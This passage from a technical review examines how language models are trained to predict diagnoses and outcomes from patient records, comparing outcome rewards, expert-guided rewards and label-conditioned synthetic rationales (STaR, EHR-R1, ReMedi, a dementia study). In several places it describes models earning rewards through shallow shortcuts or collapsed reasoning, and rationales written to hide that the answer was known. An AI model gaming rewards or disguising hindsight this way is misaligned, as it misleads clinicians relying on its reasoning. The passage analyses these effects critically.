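With outcome rewards alone, the small model surpassed GPT-4, a far larger model that scored 37.9% without special training. But the improvement was very uneven, which Lin and colleagues explain by distinguishing two kinds of failure. In the first, misapplied knowledge, the model has the relevant medical knowledge but often uses it incorrectly. Some of its 12 attempts still succeed, and training can reinforce those. In the second, missing knowledge, the model lacks a fact it needs, such as the conversion factor between two drugs, and almost never succeeds.

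Dosage conversion shows the second failure. The untrained model got at least one of 12 attempts right on only 3.4% of the training questions. On the other 97% or so, all 12 rewards were zero, so GRPO had no signal to learn from. Lin and colleagues call the share of questions with at least one correct attempt Pass@12, and propose it as a test of whether a model needs fine-tuning first. It closely predicted the gains from reinforcement learning across the seven types of calculation (R² = 0.91), although seven data points are few to base a rule on.

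The worked solutions supplied the missing conversion factors, and fine-tuning on them accounts for almost all of the gain on dosage questions. Adding reinforcement learning raised the overall score to 52.0%, compared with 48.1% for DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 200 times larger, but it made the fine-tuned model worse on risk calculations. Some of the laboratory, risk and severity questions in the test required formulas that never appeared in training, and OpenAI's o3-mini still scored clearly higher on the unseen risk and severity questions.

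Patient records lack the step-by-step solutions that come with MedCalc, so the team had GPT-4o write the starting rationales for its other tasks. The team gave GPT-4o the correct answer, told it not to mention that answer in its reasoning, and discarded low-confidence rationales. This produced 2,998 examples for matching patients to clinical trials and between 304 and 402 for each of four diseases. The method was designed to learn from outcomes, but it still relied on label-conditioned rationales to get started.

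The trial-matching task uses synthetic patient notes and has three possible answers: eligible, excluded or irrelevant. The disease tasks use real records from Stanford, and the model predicts whether a patient will receive a first diagnosis of the disease within a year of leaving hospital. The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages correct for each possible answer, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common answer. Random guessing scores about 33% on trial matching and 50% on the disease tasks.

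| Task | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial matching | 26.4 | 55.4 | 41.7 | 63.1 |
| Heart attack | 45.5 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| High blood lipids | 45.8 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 62.5 |
| High blood pressure | 48.8 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 65.5 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 54.8 | 81.8 | 69.9 | 80.4 |

With outcome rewards alone, the model nearly lost the ability to identify irrelevant trials, a serious failure that isn't visible in the trial-matching average. Its F1 score for these trials, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 29.3 to 0.5. Fine-tuning the model first prevented this. A stricter version of Pass@12 had been only 3% for irrelevant trials beforehand. But it had been 0% for eligible patients, and outcome rewards alone raised the F1 score for that group from 4.1 to 63.8. A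 low Pass@12 is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will fail.

For two of the four diseases, balanced accuracy was slightly lower when the model was fine-tuned first. Lin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the heart attack result. There were few starting examples, and a yes-or-no question may let the model earn rewards through "shallow decision rules" that predict well without robust clinical reasoning.

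They also found that the models trained only on outcomes wrote much shorter explanations for all four diseases, a pattern they call reasoning collapse. Similar models in other studies skip the reasoning and just give the answer, because an answer gets the same reward with or without an explanation. The models that had first learned from GPT-4o's rationales kept writing detailed ones, and GPT-4o preferred their reasoning for every disease. This is weak evidence of better medical reasoning, because GPT-4o was judging models that had learned to write from its own examples.

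### EAG-RL and guidance from a conventional model

Fang and colleagues tried to give the language model more guidance than a single reward for the answer. Their method, expert-attention-guided reinforcement learning (EAG-RL), uses Concare as the "expert". Concare is a conventional model designed to predict outcomes from patient records. It assigns each input an attention weight, which indicates roughly how heavily it draws on that input. EAG-RL rewards the language model for citing the features that Concare weights heavily.

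The language model ends each trace with a probability and a list of important features. The feature reward divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either list, a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

$$R_{\text{att}} = \frac{|C \cap C_{\text{exp}}|}{|C \cup C_{\text{exp}}|},$$

where C is the language model's list and C_exp is Concare's. Suppose the language model cites the invented patient's age, heart rate, oxygen saturation, D-dimer and NT-proBNP, while Concare emphasizes her breathing rate instead of the D-dimer and otherwise agrees. The lists share four features out of six, for a reward of 0.67. A second reward rises with the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The total weights this outcome reward at 60% and the feature reward at 40%.

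The starting traces come from a search instead of a stronger language model. The model breaks the prediction into smaller questions, such as whether the patient shows signs of infection, and answers them one at a time. At each step, it proposes three possible next questions and scores how useful each would be. Monte Carlo tree search explores different sequences of questions, favoring those that have led to high total rewards but still trying less explored ones. Fang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the two traces with the highest rewards. They then train it further with a modified GRPO that uses the same total reward and allows larger updates for traces in which the model was uncertain about the important features.

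For Qwen2.5-7B, they report the following ROC-AUC values:

| Training | Death, Tongji | Death, MIMIC-IV | Readmission, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but asked to work through smaller questions | 0.817 | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Fine-tuning on traces from the search | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.600 |
| The same, then GRPO with outcome reward only | 0.858 | 0.658 | 0.537 |
| Full EAG-RL | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.611 |

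The full method scored highest on all three tasks. Fang and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.62% over methods that only prompt the model, so this figure overstates the advantage over other forms of training. Adding a pure outcome reward to the fine-tuned model (third row) raised the score on one task and lowered it on the other two.

These differences are quite uncertain. Each test set has 200 patients, and only 17 in the MIMIC-IV set died in hospital. The score of 0.772 for MIMIC-IV deaths has a standard deviation of about 0.05. When the researchers removed the feature reward, the score fell only to 0.756, so the experiment provides little evidence that Concare's guidance mattered on that task. Removing the adjustable update size lowered the score much more, to 0.662.

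Fang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the features in patients' records. Concare's performance dropped sharply, while the performance of the language model trained with EAG-RL held up well. This robustness could be valuable in practice because hospitals arrange their data differently. It also suggests that the model had learned something about what the features mean.

But the feature reward doesn't measure whether the model used those features correctly. The sentence wrongly claiming that a D-dimer of 1,450 rules out a clot would count towards the overlap if Concare had emphasized the D-dimer. Fang and colleagues describe their gains as better "reasoning ability", but they mainly measured prediction.

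### When several routes lead to the same answer

Some researchers believe that outcome rewards do favour sound reasoning in the long run. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a proof based on the GRPO formula. Let α be the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and p the proportion of traces that are sound. In a large group, the average advantage of a sound trace approaches

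$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For an unsound trace the average is −p(α − β)/σ. As long as α is greater than β, training favours sound traces on average, even though it also reinforces each unsound trace that happens to succeed.

Wen and colleagues tested this on mathematics, where the condition is plausible because a faulty derivation rarely gives the right number. The same should hold for many medical calculations, and *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) claims that rewarding the final number implicitly encourages correct steps. If half of all traces are sound, and sound traces succeed 95% of the time and unsound ones 5% of the time, a sound trace has an average advantage of 0.9.

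Recorded outcomes favour sound reasoning much less when the task is predicting a diagnosis. Lin and colleagues balanced their training data, so a trace that used no information about the patient would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Even excellent reasoning will often be wrong about who has a heart attack next year. With invented success rates of 70% for sound traces and 60% for unsound ones, the average advantage of a sound trace falls to about 0.1. In the four traces for the invented patient, one sound and one unsound trace succeeded and one of each failed, so the outcomes favoured neither kind of reasoning.

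The preference reverses if the shortcut "high NT-proBNP at this age means heart failure" matches the recorded code more often than a careful argument that sometimes ends in "uncertain". β is then greater than α, and the same formula favours the shortcut. Data from more patients would help the model estimate how well the shortcut predicts the code, but would not show that the shortcut is a poor reason for ignoring a clot on a scan. Outcome training can therefore teach a model which features predict a label, but it does not determine which of several successful arguments is medically sound.

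### Predicting risk without a rationale

The lack of recorded reasoning may not matter for some purposes. Suppose a hospital can phone 50 of the 1,000 patients it discharged this week and wants to reach those most likely to be readmitted. A model that ranks patients accurately by risk would be useful even if nobody knew how it worked, and the hospital could test the ranking on past patients without any explanations.

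Conventional models already make such predictions without producing any text. Lin and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the four diseases in their study. Using only the codes for patients' past procedures, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82 for pancreatic cancer, which shows that a model can rank patients fairly well without a rationale. They did not report ROC-AUC for EHRMind, so the two can't be compared directly.

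Experiments outside medicine also suggest that written reasoning is sometimes unnecessary. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used outcome rewards to train small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. For some puzzles, the trained model's reasoning had little effect on its answer and was too vague for a second model to work out the answer from it. On these, a model trained to answer directly did about five percentage points better on average. On the remaining puzzles, the models that wrote out their reasoning did 18 points better. If medical prediction resembles the first group, a developer could drop the explanation with little loss of accuracy, and clinicians would no longer see a rationale that had little to do with the answer.

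The argument weakens when someone has to decide what to do for a patient. A nurse who phones a high-risk patient has to know whether to ask about breathlessness, a wound or a new drug, and she can't learn that from a risk score. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, observe that clinical reinforcement learning has largely focused on diagnoses because they are easier to verify, whereas a treatment decision often has no single correct answer. The steps before a treatment decision can also matter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication choice that may be correct only if someone first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs. A model that skipped those checks but named the right drug would still earn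 the full outcome reward.

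## How language models write the missing reasoning

Developers who want to train on more than recorded outcomes can have a language model write the missing reasoning. They can use a large commercial model or the same model they are about to train. Either way, they have to decide whether to give the model the correct answer before it starts writing.

### Writing with and without the answer

Let x be a patient's record, y the recorded answer and r a rationale. In forward generation, the model receives only the record and writes a rationale and an answer. The developer discards the attempt if the answer differs from y. The model samples the rationale from q(r | x), its probability distribution over rationales for that record. In label-conditioned generation, the model also receives y, so it samples the rationale from q(r | x, y).

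If a language model followed the rules of probability exactly, both methods would produce the same rationales. Forward attempts that survive the filter have the distribution

$$\frac{q(r \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, r)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

where q(y | x, r) is the chance that the model answers y after writing r, and q(y | x) is its overall chance of answering y. By Bayes' rule, this is also the definition of q(r | x, y). In practice, though, developers simply put the answer into the prompt and ask for an explanation. A model with that prompt tends to write a justification, and it may use arguments that would hardly ever have led it to the answer unaided.

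The table shows what the two methods might produce for the invented patient. All the wording is invented.

| Method | Rationale | Answer | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | A clot would explain the sudden onset, the low oxygen and the D-dimer, but the scan found none. With an NT-proBNP of 4,200, heart failure is the best remaining explanation. | Heart failure | Yes |
| Forward | She is 68, breathless and has a fast pulse. At that age the heart is usually to blame. | Heart failure | Yes |
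| Forward | The scan found no clot. Pneumonia could cause the low oxygen and fast breathing, and a severe infection can raise both blood markers. | Pneumonia | No |
| Label-conditioned | Breathlessness, fast breathing and low oxygen are typical of a failing heart. An NT-proBNP of 4,200 confirms the diagnosis. | Heart failure | Yes |

The label-conditioned rationale contains no invented facts, but it omits the possible clot. A model given the answer "heart failure" can write a convincing explanation without the D-dimer or the scan. The doctor spent much of the visit considering a clot, which a model trained on this rationale would not learn to do. Label-conditioned rationales can also discuss rejected diagnoses, but the task does little to encourage this.

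Hindsight is a bigger problem when the input stops early. Suppose a developer wants a model for use on arrival and cuts the record off before the scan. At that point, it is sensible to conclude that the patient may have a clot and needs a scan. A forward rationale that ends in "pulmonary embolism" is then reasonable, but the filter discards it because the final code was heart failure. The label-conditioned writer produces a confident explanation of why the patient has heart failure, although nobody has yet looked for a clot. Both methods favour rationales that agree with a result nobody could have known at the time. *EarlyDx* guards against the worst of this by requiring the admission evidence to partly support the diagnosis.

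The filter in forward generation also keeps lucky guesses, such as the rationale in the table that relies only on age, pulse and breathlessness. How many it keeps depends on the task. As in the previous section, let p be the share of sound traces, and let α and β be the chances that a sound and an unsound trace reach the right answer. The share of unsound traces among those kept is

$$\frac{(1-p)\beta}{p\alpha + (1-p)\beta}.$$

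If half of all traces are sound, the filter reduces the unsound share from 50% to 5% at the success rates used earlier for mathematics (95% for sound traces and 5% for unsound ones). At the rates used for diagnosis (70% and 60%), the unsound share falls only to 46%, so matching the recorded answer is a poor test of a diagnostic argument, even though it is a good test of a calculation.

### STaR and rationalization

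Label-conditioned generation began outside medicine. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training loop called the Self-Taught Reasoner, which needs about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. The model attempts every question, and the researchers keep the rationales that lead to correct answers. They fine-tune the original model on these rationales, then use the fine-tuned model to attempt the questions again.

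The loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong. The researchers therefore added a step called rationalization, in which the model receives the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and writes a rationale for it. They then delete the hint and train the model on the rationale as if it had been written without the hint.

The base model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without rationalization and 72.5% after STaR with it. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. Rationalized examples covered only 8.5% of the training questions, so a few hints on hard questions seem to have helped noticeably. On school mathematics problems, rationalization made little difference (10.7%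 with it, 10.1% without).

Zelikman and colleagues also reported problems that matter for patient records. In some rationales, the model merely asserted that the question implied the answer, which in medicine would be like writing "these findings indicate heart failure" without explaining why. When the researchers had the model make more varied attempts at each question instead of giving it hints, it produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and the models trained on them got worse. They warn that tasks that are easy to guess right, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales. Many predictions from patient records, including death and readmission, are of this kind. The researchers call the filtering of bad reasoning an open problem.

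### How EHR-R1's rationales were written

Liao and colleagues used 300,000 label-conditioned rationales for EHR-R1, and GPT-4o had more than the answer to work from when it wrote them. The examples come from MIMIC-IV. Each contains up to 24 hours of a patient's record and a question about what comes next, such as which tests staff will order, which drugs they will prescribe or which diagnosis codes they will assign. The correct answer is what the record shows next, usually several items.

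The researchers first looked for facts in the record that tend to occur with the answer. For a fact e and an answer item y, they calculated a statistic called lift:

$$\text{Lift}(e, y) = \frac{P(e, y)}{P(e)\,P(y)}.$$

A lift of 1 means the two occur together as often as chance would predict. The researchers kept a pair only if its lift was above 5 and each member appeared more than five times.

Suppose that 800 of 10,000 patients have heart failure. Staff tested 600 patients for NT-proBNP, and 360 of these had heart failure. The lift is 0.036 / (0.06 × 0.08) = 7.5, so the procedure keeps this pair. Staff also tested 1,000 patients for D-dimer, and 120 of these had heart failure, which gives a lift of 1.5. The procedure drops the D-dimer because it is only weakly associated with heart failure, even though it was a major reason the doctor ordered a scan. Hindsight can therefore shape the rationale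 before GPT-4o starts writing it. Lift also can't exceed 1/P(y), so no fact can pass the threshold for an answer that applies to more than a fifth of the cases.

The researchers then searched for a medical connection between the terms in each remaining pair, using the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database that combines many medical vocabularies and records how their terms are related. A program started from both terms and looked for a path between them, through several other terms if necessary. The researchers call the set of paths a thinking graph. They excluded many cases for which they couldn't build a graph, so the rationales leave out patients whose findings have no recognized link to the answer.

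Such a path may not make medical sense. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a 70-year-old woman has fallen and injured her face and left ankle. One path sensibly connects her cut lip to "wounds and injuries" and then to her fall. Another connects the cut lip to potassium through zinc chloride, dietary supplements and dietary potassium. Each link in the database may be true, but no doctor would use that chain to explain a cut lip.

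GPT-4o then received the record, the paths and the correct answer. The researchers told it to list the relevant findings and their times, then give the reasoning and the result. It could leave out answer items that it couldn't infer from the record, and the researchers kept a case only if at least 70% of the items remained. This precaution is useful, but it relies on GPT-4o to judge which items can be inferred, and GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning.

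GPT-4o was also told not to reveal that it had seen the answer and not to use the words "maybe", "possible" or "though". The rationales therefore read as if a very confident doctor had reasoned from the findings to the answer. If the invented patient's findings had made heart failure only somewhat more likely than pneumonia, GPT-4o would have had difficulty saying so under these rules. A model trained on such rationales may learn to sound certain regardless of the evidence.

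*Gazal-R1* used Google's Gemma 3 27B to write 107,033 examples, inventing both the patients and the reasoning. This let the developers ask for difficult circumstances directly. For cases about decisions under uncertainty, 86% of the prompts asked for critically incomplete information and 65% for conflicting data. But the cases can't be checked against real patients, and their mix reflects the developers' settings. For example, rare conditions appeared in 60% of the prompts for diagnostic cases.

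The published example from EHR-R1 shows what can go wrong when a model has to reach a given answer. The emergency department had recorded that the woman fell on or from stairs, but her final codes included a fall on the same level, meaning one that was not from a height. GPT-4o wrote that the fall from stairs "aligns with" this code and did not mention the conflict. It also cited fractures of the tibia and talus as confirmation of a fracture at the lower end of the fibula, a different bone. The record did include a fibula fracture, so this conclusion was reasonable even though the argument for it was wrong.

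GPT-4o also noted a potassium level of 7.0, well above the upper limit of 5.1. A level that high can be dangerous, or it can mean that the blood sample was damaged. A doctor could hardly ignore such a result, but GPT-4o was explaining the final codes. None of them concerned potassium, and it never mentioned the result again.

### Training EHR-R1

Liao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen in three sizes, with 1.7, 8 and 72 billion parameters. The first stage used about 3.5 million examples without reasoning. The models learned to predict the text of the records as well as the answers, and the researchers found that this worked markedly better than training on the answers alone. Predicting the text presumably taught the models what usually follows what in this hospital's records.

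The second stage added the 300,000 rationales, and the third used GRPO with at most 500 examples per task and eight attempts at each. The reward in the third stage has only two parts, one for the correct answer and one for following the required layout, although the researchers describe this stage as rewarding coherent explanations grounded in evidence.

### EHR-R1's results

The researchers tested the models on EHR-Bench, which has 24 tasks about the next event and 18 about risk, all from MIMIC-IV. No patient appears in both the training and the test data. They scored the next-event tasks by F1, which combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of recorded items that the model found. If a record lists four codes and a model predicts five, three of them correctly, these shares are 0.60 and 0.75, and the F1 score is 0.67.

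The 72-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 0.674. Qwen2.5-72B, the model it was trained from, was next best with 0.354. GPT-4o, which wrote the rationales, scored 0.316. On the risk tasks, EHR-R1 had an average ROC-AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.825 for Qwen3-235B.

These differences are large, but they compare a model trained on millions of examples from one hospital with models that had no such training. The researchers partly compensated by giving the other models a list of up to 100 possible answers, but a list doesn't teach them the hospital's habits. EHR-R1's lead was very large on some record-keeping tasks, such as predicting which dated entries would appear next in an intensive-care chart (0.976 against 0.510 for Qwen2.5-72B), and much smaller on discharge diagnosis codes (0.409 against 0.281).

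Results on other tests were more modest. On a separate set of MIMIC-IV cases involving four abdominal diseases, EHR-R1 scored 0.891 for identifying the main disease, barely above DeepSeek-R1's 0.884. On Stanford records, which it had not seen in training, its average ROC-AUC was about 10% higher than the comparison models'. This result is better evidence that EHR-R1 learned something useful beyond one hospital's practices, but we can't tell from it which part of the training was responsible.

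The researchers also compared the model at different points in training. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter version's F1 scores for three groups of tasks and for all tasks about the next event. The overall averages in this comparison are slightly lower than those in the main results.

| Version | Diagnoses | Procedures | Services and orders | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.331 | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.332 |
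| Trained without rationales | 0.430 | 0.437 | 0.557 | 0.604 |
| Full training, direct answer | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.662 | 0.628 |
| Full training, reasoning first | 0.470 | 0.449 | 0.691 | 0.642 |

Nearly 90% of the overall improvement came before the model was trained on any rationales. The later stages added 0.038, improving predictions of services and orders the most and predictions of diagnoses and procedures only a little. In the two smaller models, the fully trained version was slightly worse at predicting procedures than the version trained without rationales.

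Even the 0.038 can't be credited to the rationales alone, because the fully trained model also had three more passes through 300,000 examples and then reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the rationales, Liao and colleagues would have needed to give another model the same additional training on the same cases with the reasoning removed, which they did not do.

The comparison provides some evidence that the model learned a useful way of reasoning. The trained model's score rose from 0.628 to 0.642 when it wrote out its reasoning, whereas the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when it reasoned first (0.229 against 0.243). A model that had learned only the style of the rationales might not have benefited from writing them.

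The risk results have even less to do with the synthetic rationales. Liao and colleagues wrote no rationales for the risk tasks, because the thinking graph needs an answer with medical content, such as a disease or a drug, and the answers to these tasks are only "yes" or "no". They believe reinforcement learning transferred some of the reasoning ability to the risk tasks, but the model that achieved the average ROC-AUC of 0.952 had never learned from a risk prediction with a rationale.

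### What the experts checked

Experts rated how well 100 of EHR-R1's rationales, spread over eight tasks, supported their labels. The average score was above 4 on a five-point scale. The experts gave lower scores on all eight tasks to rationales that GPT-4o had written without the thinking graph. The graph therefore seems to have helped GPT-4o find more evidence for its conclusions, even though some of its paths ran indirectly through zinc chloride.

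But the rating form instructed the experts to treat the result as correct and did not include the patient's record, so they could not have noticed if GPT-4o had made up a finding or left out an important one. If the sample had included the invented patient's label-conditioned rationale, an expert would have seen a high NT-proBNP and a diagnosis of heart failure, but not the D-dimer or the scan, and might well have given the rationale full marks.

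A score of 4 points is weak evidence that a rationale matches the patient's record, as the form's own example shows. The example concerns a patient with diabetes. According to the rationale, the patient also has high blood pressure and takes amlodipine, and should continue taking it. Neither the high blood pressure nor the amlodipine appears in the findings listed above the rationale. The form's explanation for the score is that most of the conclusion is supported and the rest is a reasonable inference. An expert who couldn't see the record couldn't tell whether the patient took amlodipine.

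An expert could still have noticed some medical errors, such as a fibula fracture inferred from a broken tibia. But the scale measured support rather than medical validity, and a label-conditioned rationale is particularly likely to score well on support because the model was asked to support the label. The same model could probably have written a convincing case for pneumonia if the record had carried that code by mistake.

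### ReMedi and the hard cases

*ReMedi* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ways of writing rationales to predict death, readmission and length of stay. It trains HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model that already writes out its reasoning, on examples the model generates itself, without help from a larger model.

The model first attempts each case from the record alone, and the researchers keep the rationales that reach the right answer. When it gets a case wrong, they give it the answer as a hint, have it write several rationales, and keep one that reaches that answer. They remove any rationale that mentions the hint and drop cases the model still gets wrong. Before the first round, they run a warm-up with hints and repeated attempts on every case, because the untrained model does so poorly on these tasks.

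After fine-tuning the model on the kept rationales, the researchers train it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts. Each pair has one rationale that reached the recorded answer and one for the same patient that didn't. Training makes the successful rationale more likely relative to the other. The researchers can therefore use failed attempts that STaR would have thrown away, but the only reason for preferring one rationale is still that it reached the recorded answer.

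All the patients came from MIMIC-IV, and each task had 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The readmission task covers the 15 days after discharge, and the length-of-stay task has four possible answers. KARE is an earlier method that trains on a larger model's rationales and adds information from a medical knowledge graph.

| Method | Death at next visit | Readmission | Length of stay |
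|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, untrained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 88.9 | 69.2 | 39.9 |
| KARE | 95.9 | 81.2 | 40.4 |
| ReMedi | 97.7 | 90.5 | 55.6 |
| ReMedi, repeated rounds | 97.8 | 91.5 | 56.1 |

Even without DPO, ReMedi reached 84.4% on readmission, compared with 69.2% for fine-tuning on labels alone. This is the most favourable evidence for synthetic rationales in these experiments, but ReMedi also differs from label-only fine-tuning in other ways, including its warm-up and choice of examples.

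Cao and colleagues also ran STaR on the readmission task, where it reached only 59.1%. They attribute ReMedi's advantage mainly to how it handles hard cases. But STaR also retries failed cases with the answer as a hint, and they did not test ReMedi without this step. The warm-up, the multiple attempts per case or DPO could explain much of the difference.

ReMedi's readmission results call for caution. The model correctly identified all of the several hundred patients who were not readmitted and 80.6% of those who were. Treating its yes-or-no answers as risk scores gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.90. EHR-R1 reached 0.756 for readmission within 30 days on the same database, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two studies selected their patients differently and used different time limits. Still, readmission depends on so much outside the record that a model with no false alarms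 is surprising. Cao and colleagues don't explain this result. Something in the preparation of the data may have made the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in a hospital.

The researchers checked whether the rationales agreed with the answers. Reviewers read 80 of ReMedi's readmission responses and found agreement in 92.5%, compared with 60% for KARE. ReMedi's six mismatches were all among the 40 responses in one of the two outcome groups, but the paper's text and table disagree about which group it was. Agreement is a minimum requirement, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too little access to medical experts to check whether the reasoning was clinically correct.

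The ReMedi case study involves three patients with appendicitis. One had no chronic illness, one had asthma and one had cancer, and only the patient with cancer was readmitted. The untrained model wrongly predicted readmission for the patient with asthma. Its rationale was that a chronic illness and possible complications of surgery made a return likely. ReMedi predicted no readmission, because the record showed no drugs or procedures for the asthma and so no sign that it was about to flare up.

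Cao and colleagues see this as a finer assessment of risk, and the second argument does reflect the record more closely. But the untrained model predicted readmission for almost everyone, so any training that made it predict readmission less often could have corrected this case. ReMedi's training procedure also selected between the arguments based on the patient's outcome. If the patient had come back after ten days with an infected wound, it would have kept the argument about chronic illness and complications and rejected the one about well-controlled asthma, even though the record at discharge would have been the same.

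## Whether training on synthetic rationales improves prediction

Testing whether synthetic rationales help a model predict requires training the same model twice on the same patients, with and without the rationale in the target text. Liao and colleagues did not do this for EHR-R1, and ReMedi differed from its label-only comparison in several ways. Su and colleagues ran the comparison on a large scale for dementia, and the models trained to write a rationale before the label did clearly worse than those trained without one.

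### The dementia experiment

The records came from UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, and covered 42,566 participants. Of these, 8,802 later received a first diagnosis code for Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. The other 33,764 were controls without such a code, matched to the cases by sex and by the ages at which their records ended. The researchers deleted the last year of records before each dementia diagnosis. The model had to predict whether a dementia code would appear within five years.

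Each record is a short list of events with the person's age at each one. One man's list includes an alcohol-related disorder at 58, epilepsy at 62, a depressive episode at 69, poor results on a reasoning test at 70 and disease of the brain's blood vessels at 73. There are 1,167 possible entries, but the average person has only 17.7 of them. No single entry is enough for a prediction, so a model has to combine many weak signals.

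GPT-5.2 wrote the rationales after seeing both the record and the correct label, with instructions to use only evidence in the record. Free rationales were paragraphs of six to eight sentences, and stepwise rationales went through the relevant events, the overall risk and the conclusion. In both formats, the label came last. A third kind of training target contained only the label.

Su and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with three amounts of training data and four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training update). They had each trained model generate answers in seven ways. They calculated the risk score from the relative weights that the model gave to "1" and "0" when it reached the label. In all, they tested 504 configurations on the same 853 patients.

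| Measure | Label only | Free rationale, then label | Stepwise rationale, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ROC-AUC | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.592 |
| Best ROC-AUC | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Mean F1 | 0.332 | 0.284 | 0.291 |
| Mean share of dementia cases found | 0.256 | 0.237 | 0.228 |

Even the best rationale-trained configuration ranked patients less well than a typical label-only one (median ROC-AUC 0.755). The size of this gap is more persuasive than the paper's p-values, which are below 10⁻⁵¹ for the differences in mean ROC-AUC. Those p-values overstate the evidence because the 504 configurations come from only 72 trained models and all share one cohort and one test set.

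Models trained on rationales did not catch up with label-only models even with more data. When the training set grew from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples, the mean ROC-AUC of label-only models rose from 0.707 to 0.771. Models trained on free rationales gained 0.030, and those trained on stepwise rationales hardly improved. Qwen3-8B, which its developers built with more emphasis on reasoning, did better than Qwen2.5 when trained to output only a label and worse when trained to output a rationale as well.

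The researchers also compared the errors of the best label-only and best free-rationale configurations. Of the 853 test patients, 189 later developed dementia. The label-only model identified 91 of them and raised 26 false alarms, while the free-rationale model identified 77 and raised 86. Some of the free-rationale model's highest scores went to people with eye disorders, lung disease or a duodenal ulcer, which indicate generally poor health more than approaching dementia.

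The label-only model caught 42 people with dementia whom the free-rationale model missed. The free-rationale model's explanations for these people tended to mention high blood pressure, diabetes or depression and then discount them because the record contained no dementia code. But no record contained one, because the researchers had cut off the records of people with dementia a year before their first code, and the controls never received one. It is natural to mention a missing code when explaining why someone stayed healthy, but this can't distinguish between patients when every record lacks one.

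### Whether poor rationales were to blame

The simplest explanation would be that GPT-5.2 wrote bad rationales. Su and colleagues asked a clinical expert to rate a sample of them for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. Average scores, apparently out of 10, ranged from 7.00 to 8.67. Fidelity had the lowest average for men (7.83) and tied for the lowest for women (7.00). The expert confirmed that the rationales interpreted the diagnosis codes accurately and did not invent facts about patients.

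This is one expert's judgement of what was probably a small sample, since the paper attributes much of the difference between men's and women's scores to a single rationale. The expert also wasn't judging predictive value. A rationale that cites diabetes is medically accurate, because diabetes raises the risk of dementia, but many of the controls had diabetes too, which a reader who sees one patient at a time can't see.

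The second test used rationales as examples in a prompt, without training. Before each question, the researchers gave the models five worked cases, each with a record, a rationale and a probability. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.552 when the untrained models gave only a probability, 0.563 when they reasoned first and 0.648 with the five examples. The models' reasoning also became more specific. With the examples, 80% of Qwen3-8B's rationales mentioned neurological problems or delirium, compared with 13% when it reasoned without them.

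Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales contain useful information and that the harm comes from training on them. The first conclusion needs another control, because they didn't test five examples with the rationales removed. Examples can help in other ways, such as by showing the model what range of probabilities to use. Without examples, Qwen3-8B never gave a patient a risk above 0.35 when it reasoned before answering. The rationales in the examples also came from a newer model, GPT-5.4, so they were the same kind of rationale as those used in training, but not the same texts. The 0.648 result is still far below what label-only training achieved.

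### Why training on rationales could do harm

Su and colleagues attribute the damage to a conflict between writing plausible rationales and distinguishing cases from controls. GPT-5.2 picked out conditions that plausibly supported the known outcome. A model that learns to write such rationales gives weight to signs of poor health that are also common among the controls.

They also argue that when the target includes a rationale, the label contributes very little to the training loss, because it makes up less than 2% of a typical target.

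The comparison of formats can't separate these causes from a third possible cause, the label's position, because every target with a rationale was long, contained a plausible story and ended with the label. Moving the label to the front of the same texts would help separate the causes. If the model then predicted well, crowding out couldn't be the main problem, because the label's share of the loss would be just as small.

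There is a good reason to suspect the position of the label. With the rationale first, the model meets a different situation in use from the one it met in training. During training, it learns to predict the label y from the patient's record X and a rationale whose writer already knew y:

$$p(y \mid X, R(X, y)).$$

GPT-5.2 was instructed to explain how a positive patient's history could lead to dementia and why a negative patient's risk appeared lower. A sentence such as "these findings make near-term risk high" therefore nearly reveals the label. The model being trained can predict the label very well from the direction of the argument, so it has little need to use the record.

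The training rationales were written with knowledge of the outcome and were always right about it. For a new patient, the model has to write its own rationale r without that knowledge. The opening sentences of r already favour one outcome, but only as a guess. The model then predicts the label from r with the confidence it learned from the training rationales.

In principle, the order shouldn't matter. By the rules of probability,

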